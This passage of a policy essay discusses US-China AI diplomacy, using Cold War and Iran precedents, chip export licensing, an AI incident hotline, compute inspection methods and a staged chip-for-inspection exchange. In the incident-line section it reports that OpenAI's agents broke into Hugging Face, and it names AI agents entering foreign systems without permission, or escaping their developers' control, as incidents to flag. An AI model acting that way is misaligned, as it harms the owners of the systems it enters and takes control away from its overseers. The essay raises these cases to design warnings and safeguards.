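McGuire could reply that the test moratorium rested on separate declarations and that the Antarctic Treaty wasn't a nuclear negotiation between two countries. He could add that the moratorium failed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with hardly any warning. In October it exploded the largest bomb ever tested. His claim is therefore right about binding limits on arsenals, but wrong if it means that rivals need a catastrophe or a large gap in power before they can agree on anything. The United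 States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on restraint where it required little sacrifice and each could check the other. Detection stations could pick up large tests in the atmosphere, and inspectors could visit Antarctica.

### NATO's missiles and talks

In 1979 NATO threatened to deploy new missiles and, in the same decision, offered talks and promised to withdraw 1,000 older American nuclear warheads from Europe. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its own missiles of the same kind. Moscow refused, and many critics thought he had chosen the terms so that it would.

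After the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in late 1983, Reagan made a friendlier speech in January 1984, but the two sides didn't agree on new talks for another year. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a deal on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to American missile defence. The treaty that followed in December required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles, 1,000 more than the United States, and let each side inspect the other's bases.

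Whether NATO's firmness or Gorbachev's own aims mattered more, the case shows how publicly stated terms and a reputation for firmness can ease the move to conciliation. Because Reagan's offer had been public since 1981, Gorbachev knew what would satisfy him, and Reagan could hardly reject his own terms. The treaty had critics in Washington, including Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, who attacked the emerging deal in the newspapers. But few people could accuse Reagan of being soft on the Soviet Union, and the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

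A government that starts with pressure could publish its conciliatory offer along with the restriction. McGuire's plan for AI lacks such an offer, so a future Chinese leader who wanted a deal wouldn't know what to accept.

### Iran from sanctions to a deal and back

Iran shows that pressure can lead to a deal and that a leader's successor can easily undo it. In 2003 Iran had fewer than 200 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. It suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany. In 2005 it proposed starting with 3,000 centrifuges under inspection, but the Europeans, backed by Washington, wanted it to have none.

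Over the next decade, the United Nations, the United States and the European Union imposed increasingly harsh sanctions. By 2013 Iran's oil exports had fallen by about half, but Iran had roughly 19,000 centrifuges. American and Iranian officials had begun meeting secretly in Oman in 2012, and the Americans had signaled they might accept some enrichment. After Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency in June 2013 by promising to improve the economy, the talks moved quickly.

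Iran and the governments negotiating with it began with a small exchange. In November 2013 Iran agreed to stop its most advanced enrichment for six months, and the other governments released some of its frozen money in instalments. The full deal of July 2015 cut Iran's centrifuges to about 6,100 and its enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, and required extensive inspections. The main sanctions relief came in January 2016, after inspectors had confirmed the cuts.

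Sanctions gave Iran a strong reason to bargain, but the deal also required the Americans to drop their demand that Iran enrich no uranium. They accepted more centrifuges than Iran had proposed ten years earlier, though with better inspections. A government that delays an offer should consider both how much the rival may weaken and what it may build in the meantime.

The deal allowed any of its major participants to bring back UN sanctions without facing a veto, and European governments did so in September 2025. Iran had less protection against an American withdrawal. President Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and in March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel it. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was meeting its nuclear limits.

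Trump hoped to get a better deal through a policy he called "maximum pressure", the phrase McGuire uses for his own plan. Iran waited a year and then exceeded the deal's limits in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent purity, when the deal allowed only 3.67 per cent. When President Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president wouldn't leave it, and Biden couldn't give one.

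### What to relax first

The leading state should first offer something that the rival wants but could not use to do much harm if it gave nothing in return. The easing of the H200 rule in January 2026 was a poor test of conciliation because Beijing hadn't asked for the chips and Washington announced no wider change in policy.

Licences for rented computing would be a better start, since China has protested against losing this access and the United States could easily withdraw it again. In January, before the licensing deadline for existing data centres, BIS could announce that it will approve a first group of renewable 90-day licences for companies doing civilian work.

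The steps that show the most about American intentions may have nothing to do with chips.

| American step | What China could gain if it gave nothing back | What the step would show |
|---|---|---|
| Share a method for testing AI safety | Safer Chinese models | Little, since the United States loses almost nothing |
| License rented computing equal to 10,000 H100s for 90 days | A slight increase in computing power | That Washington can relax a rule, but not much about its long-term aims |
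| Publish what China would have to do to end a major chip restriction | A clearer idea of American priorities | That the restriction has an end, if Washington then keeps its word |
| Let neutral observers confirm that American companies limit how they use AI to build better AI | Some knowledge of American methods, and time to catch up | A great deal, since a country seeking permanent dominance would be reluctant to accept this |

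The last step would require the largest sacrifice and be the hardest to get through Congress, so the United States should begin with steps that require smaller sacrifices. But China could reasonably remain suspicious until the United States does something that a country trying to win outright would avoid.

### Whether to announce the change

Osgood recommends announcing the plan, and the experiments support this. Announcing it lets the rival see that separate decisions belong together. It also stops the leader from later presenting a routine decision as a concession.

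Kennedy's promise to remove American missiles from Turkey is the best argument for keeping concessions secret. If he had announced it during the Cuban missile crisis, his allies and critics might have made the trade impossible. But because the promise was secret, Khrushchev seemed to have retreated for very little, which weakened him at home, and Americans believed for years that firmness alone had worked. A leader also can't use a secret concession to build public support for the next one.

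Washington could privately give Beijing the details of its first conciliatory step a few weeks ahead, so that Chinese officials can prepare a response, and then announce the step publicly. It should say what kinds of response it would welcome without making the first step depend on one. The United States and the Soviet Union used this approach with nuclear weapons in 1991. President Bush announced in September that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. They moved much faster than treaty negotiators could have, but they agreed on no inspections, so neither side could be sure that the other had completed its cuts.

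### Making a step reversible and knowing when to stop

The simplest safeguard is an expiry date. A 90-day licence ends unless officials renew it, so they can punish bad behaviour without a new decision. A government can also pay money in instalments, as with Iran in 2013, and supply rented computing in the same way. It should treat a sale of chips as permanent and leave it until later.

A step that is easy to reverse can also be less valuable to the rival. A Chinese developer won't plan a nine-month training run around a licence that could disappear after three months. Washington could lengthen the licences as China responds, from 90 days to six months and then a year. The United States would also be giving up more with each step, which would make the step more convincing.

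The leader should decide in advance how long to keep taking conciliatory steps without a response. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. Reagan declined. The Soviet Union extended its halt several times, then resumed testing in February 1987. The halt won Gorbachev sympathy abroad and may have made his later offers more believable, but the United States kept testing. Washington might try three small steps over six months and, if it gets no response, pause while leaving its last offer open.

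Officials should look beyond the issue on which they made the concession before concluding that the rival has not responded. In 1963 the Soviet Union first responded to a halt in nuclear tests by changing its position at the United Nations. China might respond to computing licences by speeding up magnet exports or naming someone to answer the AI incident line.

The United States should respond differently if China exploits its offer than if China ignores it. If a Chinese company used rented chips for forbidden military work, the United States should end that company's licence and explain why, but keep the other licences in place. The experiment on penalties suggests that equal retaliation helps an offer of cooperation more than a larger or smaller response does. Cancelling the whole plan over one violation would give its opponents an easy way to end it.

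Even a well-planned series of steps may work only when the rival already wants better relations. Heinrich's *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism* cites Colin Gray's paradox that arms control is realistic only when countries don't need it. The Cold War cases don't fully support this, since the 1963 agreements came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But Khrushchev in 1963, Gorbachev in 1987 and Rouhani in 2013 all had their own reasons to want a deal. Small steps can show whether a Chinese leader has such reasons too.

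### Binding the next government

No American president can fully bind the next. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which makes it harder to approve and politically harder to abandon. The 1987 missile treaty lasted 31 years, but Trump withdrew from it in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it. An ordinary law would be easier to pass than a treaty and would outlast a change of president, though Congress could later repeal it.

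*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that a leader's promise becomes more credible when competing companies make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. A leader who planned to break the promise would be harming the country's own firms. If American cloud companies built data centres for licensed Chinese customers, they would lobby any future president to keep the licences. That lobbying could stop the United States from ending the licences if China cheated, so the contracts should state from the start what would end the service.

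Companies invest only if they believe the deal will last. After 2016 many European banks avoided Iran because they feared American sanctions would return. The French oil company Total signed a large gas contract there in 2017 and left the next year. Iran received less from the deal than its leaders had promised the public, which weakened the deal's supporters.

A rival can also punish a particular leader for breaking a deal. McGillivray and Smith (2000) study punishments that last only as long as that leader stays in power. China could announce that if an American president broke an AI agreement, it would stop cooperating with that president but restore the agreement under the next. American voters would then have a reason to replace the leader who broke it, and a successor would gain from returning to it. Iran's experience suggests a limit to this, since Biden's election didn't restore its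 trust when another change of president was only four years away.

The safest approach is to ensure that neither side has given up much more than it has received at any point when the other might leave. If the United States supplies three months of computing for three months of inspections, a new president who ends the arrangement harms future cooperation but doesn't deprive China of anything it has already earned. Larger commitments, such as closing a data centre or handing over chips, could wait until both governments have kept the smaller ones through at least one change of leadership, if AI develops slowly enough.

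## Setting up talks and agreeing on an exchange

If an exchange proceeds in small, matched steps, officials have to meet often enough to agree on each one. The United States and China had no standing body for AI talks until September 2026, and it is still hard to tell how much the new body does.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks when they met near San Francisco in 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, while the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure". Former Biden officials say the Chinese tied progress on safety to the United States unwinding its chip controls, The Korea Times reports. The Americans refused, and there was no second round under Biden.

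In November 2024 the two presidents agreed on one sentence affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. Neither had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine, so the promise required them to give up little.

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026 but announced few details, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first session in New York on 20 September. It was part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two sides would set up an "incident line" and then discuss protocols for dangers such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who don't work for a government (*US, China to meet again on AI safety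 in two months*).

At the end of Xi's visit that week, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding about military decisions. VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement from the talks, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí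 rozhodovat algoritmus*. Yet the leaders could put a shared principle in writing when they wanted to, since on the day of the meeting Trump, Xi and Putin declared in writing that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war.

For now, the understanding rests only on Bessent's account of a conversation, and his words leave its scope unclear. According to The Straits Times, he told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The broader version would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the narrower one would let a general approve an offensive and leave every strike to software. Neither government has explained what counts as major or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

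Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so the announcement is at least a change of tone.

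### Whether officials met in November

It is unclear whether the formal round promised for November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that it had happened or reported any result.

China's commerce ministry does publicise much smaller meetings. When a working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, the ministry put out a statement the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The AI round may have been delayed, or the officials may have met and found nothing they could both announce.

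Washington might also count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. Bessent said on 10 November that the summit would advance the AI dialogue (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But five days after the presidents met, the Chinese magazine Caixin published an article by Abiri that still described the next round as due that month.

### Keeping chip controls out of the talks, or putting them in

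In 2026 Washington kept export controls separate from its AI talks with China. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the United States had taken export controls that concern national security "off the table" in September's trade talks, and that nobody had raised them in the AI session. So China had dropped, at least for that day, the demand that stalled the Geneva talks.

Keeping safety talks separate from export controls protects accident warnings from the chip dispute. If the United States granted chip licences in exchange for a hotline, it would have to offer something for the next safety measure too. Talks can also be useful without producing an agreement. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society event that they show Washington where Chinese AI is going and help it understand China's vulnerabilities and how to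 exploit them. A Chinese official who read that might well send only diplomats to the next round, without engineers.

Separation fails if the talks never reach anything that requires either side to give up much. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). On those terms, China has reason to share warnings but little reason to limit its own training.

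The subjects are also not fully separate. Bessent and He Lifeng lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, and officials prepared the November round within the trade negotiations. If the truce collapses on 10 January, the AI dialogue could collapse with it. The rule on rented computing was the first test of whether the subjects could be kept apart. China protested through its ministries, but Xi still spoke about AI safety three days later. That suggests China kept the subjects separate, unless it then put off the round on 27 November because of the rule.

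Linking the subjects would give China that reason, but it failed in Geneva because China asked for a large concession before the two sides had agreed on anything smaller. It can also fail in Washington, where Congress may forbid a concession that negotiators have already promised.

It is also dangerous to have the same officials negotiate everything. Trump went to Shenzhen wanting Xi to buy more from American farmers. A team that handles both soybeans and chips may be tempted to license chip exports in return for soybean purchases.

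The two governments could avoid most of these problems with separate teams and a short written rule. One team would run the incident line, which would stay open during any dispute, and neither side could demand concessions for keeping it open. A second team, including officials who issue export licences, would negotiate access to chips in return for inspections. AI controls could be eased only in return for commitments on AI.

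### Which subjects to take first

A good first subject reveals few secrets and lets each side see whether the other is keeping its word.

| Subject, easiest first | What a government would have to reveal | How the other could check |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of incidents | That one of its companies lost control of something | Compare the warning with its own network records |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Some of what it knows about them, and how | See whether accounts close and attacks stop |
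| Testing methods | Which abilities worry it, and perhaps how to measure them | Run the tests on its own models, though it can't see whether the other side uses them |
| Military limits | Very little, if it only makes a promise | Almost no way, since a software update can remove the human |
| Limits on training | Where its chips are and what they are doing | Inspections, power readings and chip counts |

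Each side would give up almost nothing by promising military limits, but the promise would be nearly impossible to verify. Training limits are easier to verify because large data centres are hard to hide, but each side would have to let the other inspect its most valuable industry. Military limits come before training limits here only because the two governments can state a principle now and work on the details later.

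Neither government wants a terrorist to build a biological weapon, so both have a reason to cooperate against misuse by non-state groups. They would find it harder to agree on who belongs to a state. Washington suspects that Beijing directs some hackers who claim to be independent, and Beijing might use a protocol for sharing information about non-state groups to ask about dissidents. A first agreement could avoid both problems by covering only biological weapons and attacks on hospitals.

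Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Abiri would go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to regulation, but each government could still enforce the requirements on its own companies without admitting foreign inspectors. Some tests are dangerous to share, because a thorough test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain instructions that would help someone make one. The two sides could exchange the general design of such tests and keep the questions secret.

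### What an incident line needs

The two governments still have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that they also have to settle what happens after an alert. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether the definition of an incident would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

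The United States and the Soviet Union settled similar questions in a few sentences of a 1971 agreement. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless.

For AI, the definition should be based on what happened, not on who intended it, because nobody knows that in the first hours. It could cover an AI agent that has entered a computer system in the other country without permission, and a model that its developer can no longer stop. The first version should leave out stolen models, because if someone steals an American model's weights, the main suspect may be the government receiving the warning, and the warning would amount to an accusation.

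The threshold for alerts matters because too many are almost as bad as none. Suppose American companies record 3,000 unauthorised actions by their agents in a year, and six of them reach a Chinese power grid or hospital. If the Americans report everything, Chinese duty officers will get about eight messages a day and soon stop reading them carefully. But waiting for proof of damage would make the warning too late. The Americans could send an urgent warning within an hour when an agent reaches power, water, health, financial or military systems, or when its developer can't stop it, and report the rest in a monthly summary.

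Bessent and He Lifeng can lead a dialogue, but they can't be available at all hours. Each side needs an office staffed day and night, with an engineer who understands the other side's messages and an official who can wake the president's staff. An emergency line won't help if the person with authority refuses to answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

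A developer will usually know about an incident before its government does. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If the platform had been Chinese, the American duty officer could have warned Beijing only after OpenAI told someone in Washington. The line therefore depends on a law requiring developers to report such incidents within about an hour. China needs a similar law, and its office needs permission to pass companies' reports to foreigners.

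The receiver of a warning should acknowledge it within minutes. The sender should stop the agent, or admit that it can't, and hand over technical records within a day. The receiver could promise to use the line before retaliating, while keeping the right to disconnect or block the agent at once. A warning shouldn't excuse the sender from responsibility, because otherwise a government could attack on purpose and then report an accident.

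An AI line could have a yearly review like the one the two armed forces already hold, plus a monthly test call. The armed forces met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while the chip rule was taking effect, and reviewed how well both had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air (Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026)). The AI arrangement would also need to guard against cancellation, because China cancelled the military talks in August 2022 after Pelosi visited Taiwan and didn't resume them until 2024.

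### What inspectors could check

Limits on training need much more than a hotline between the two states. Ansari rates 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or restrict computing, and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

Cloud companies' billing records can already be used to check how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they don't cover a company's own data centre or a customer who spreads the work across several providers. Electricity use is also easy to measure and reveals a large cluster of chips, but not whether the cluster is training an AI model or simulating the climate.

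In tests, software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power use, network traffic and chip activity. But suppose a data centre has permission only to run finished models, and 100 of its 10,000 jobs are secret training. Software that is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job would flag 95 of those 100, but also 495 of the 9,900 permitted jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be real. Inspectors would have to follow up every alarm. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who is trying to fool it.

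The most direct check would be a meter inside the chip that counts its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an owner may be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and four more years to spread them widely enough. If work began now, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, so an agreement in the next two years will have to rely on people, records and electricity readings.

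An agreement can work even if cheating is possible. Ansari recommends the standard used for nuclear inspections, where seals and cameras reveal tampering but don't prevent it. A country that breaks a seal may gain a few weeks, but the other side finds out and can stop whatever it was giving in return.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a plan modelled on the nuclear treaties. An international agency would certify countries that regulate their most advanced AI properly, and only those countries could import the best chips. The plan begins with a registry that gives every advanced chip an identity number, then adds random audits and records of each sale, and leaves special hardware until later. An auditor could also send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in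 time might be busy with an undeclared training run.

In one way, chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that 6 to 59 manufacturers make each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But the plan assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of compute. If better algorithms let a small, hidden data centre train a dangerous model, counting chips would miss it. The plan also requires China to accept an agency that decides whether China's laws are good enough, which is a lot to ask in an opening offer.

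### Selling older chips by the meter

The United States could offer China a limited supply of older chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan propose letting American companies sell only chips that match the best ones China already makes in quantity, and capping the number so that total American compute stays about eight or nine times China's. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would allow sales only while the ratio is at least ten to one.

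This proposal is for an American export policy that requires nothing from China. It would also suit a bargain, because the United States could make each batch depend on an inspection.

The calculation is simple if everyone knows the totals. Suppose the United States has the equivalent of 28 million H100s and China has 2.8 million, which is ChinaTalk's central estimate from April. The ratio is ten to one, the cut-off in Moolenaar's rule. If the cut-off were nine to one, China could have 3.11 million, or about 310,000 more. At eight to one, it could have 700,000 more.

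But if China has 1.8 million chips, the bottom of ChinaTalk's range, a nine-to-one rule would allow 1.3 million more. If it has 4.8 million, the top of the range, it is already over the limit. The uncertainty about China's stock is much larger than the sales the rule is supposed to control.

China could reduce the uncertainty by declaring its stock, but it would have a reason to declare too little, since a smaller stock would entitle it to more chips under the rule. Inspectors would therefore have to check the figure. Phillips-Robins and Tan also warn against updating the estimate only once a year, because a mistake would wrongly allow or block a whole year of orders, and any chips wrongly exported would last for several years. Exporting chips in small quarterly batches would limit the damage.

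China has also ordered few H200s, even though they are better than anything the matching rule would allow. An American negotiator should therefore begin with something China is using now and is about to lose.

### One exchange in stages

Rented computing fits that description, so the following invented exchange starts there and moves on to chips.

| Stage | The United States gives | China gives | Check | If it fails |
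|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | 90-day licences to rent the equivalent of 10,000 H100s at one Malaysian data centre | A neutral auditor sees who the customers are and what kinds of job they run | Billing records, electricity use and software that recognises training | The licences run out |
| Months 4–9 | 20,000 older chips a quarter, all for one site in China | Inspectors may visit the site at a day's notice | Serial numbers and electricity use | The next batch stops, and China keeps at most 40,000 chips |
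| Months 10–15 | A six-month suspension of one recent restriction | A list of all its large AI data centres | Spot visits, heat images from satellites and sales records | The restriction returns on a set date |
| From month 16 | A limit on its largest training runs, with inspectors in American data centres | The same limit and the same inspections | Neutral inspectors in both countries | Either side can leave with 60 days' notice, and both return to the terms of months 10–15 |

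The agreement should settle in advance what counts as a breach. For instance, if the auditor loses access for five days, the service stops on the sixth, without a meeting or a decision by the president.

The chips sent in months four to nine can't be recovered, so the batches are small. Even if China kept both batches and expelled the inspectors, the 40,000 H200s would add only about 1.4 per cent to its stock, based on ChinaTalk's central estimate. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 1,000 of the first 20,000 had gone to a secret site, checking 60 serial numbers at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 200 had gone, inspectors would have to check about 300 for the same chance.

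Anyone can check whether a government has suspended an export restriction, but its officials can still process licences slowly. Sky News Arabia, citing the Financial Times, reports that Washington accuses Beijing of not making rare earths easier to get, although China has suspended some of its controls. The agreement should therefore include a count of the licences granted and the days each one took.

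The last stage is by far the hardest. American and Chinese companies would both fear that inspectors were spies, and neither government has accepted anything like these inspections. If the exchange began in January 2027, this stage would start in April 2028, later than many forecast dates for superhuman AI researchers. Officials should therefore start drafting its rules when the exchange begins, while the earlier stages show whether the two sides can keep a small promise. Trump and Xi could approve the first stage in Miami this month, two months before existing data centres need licences for their Chinese customers.

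### A simulation of bargaining over chip controls

It is unclear whether anyone would propose such an exchange unprompted. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to represent the companies, agencies and other groups that a policy affects. They built each agent from dated public records, such as votes, lobbying reports and company filings, and gave it some information the others lacked. Agents could then approach a named partner with a joint proposal that set out what they offered, what they needed and why both would gain.

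When the agents bargained over chip controls, none of their coalitions included both American and Chinese members. After the researchers required the agents to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had members from both countries.

This is weak evidence about governments. The requirement pushed the agents towards the result, and almost half of the coalitions still didn't cross. An agent also risks nothing when it joins a coalition, whereas a Chinese minister who proposed a deal with Nvidia could lose his job. Public records don't contain the private fears and orders that determine how governments bargain. The language models behind the agents may also have learned in training how the chip dispute developed, even if the researchers kept later events out of the instructions.

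Le and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether such agents can stand in for real groups. They cite findings that role-played agents agree with each other too readily, and a review in which 15 of 35 studies judged their results only by whether they looked plausible. In their tests, splitting the problem among separate agents was no better at predicting who would gain or lose from a policy than using a single model trained on the records.

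The result does fit the actual talks in one respect, since the AI dialogue began only after two presidents told their officials to hold one. A more useful experiment would take a deal whose outcome is known, such as the July 2025 exchange of chip-design software for magnets, and test whether agents built on a model trained only on material from before the deal reached the same exchange without being pushed to.
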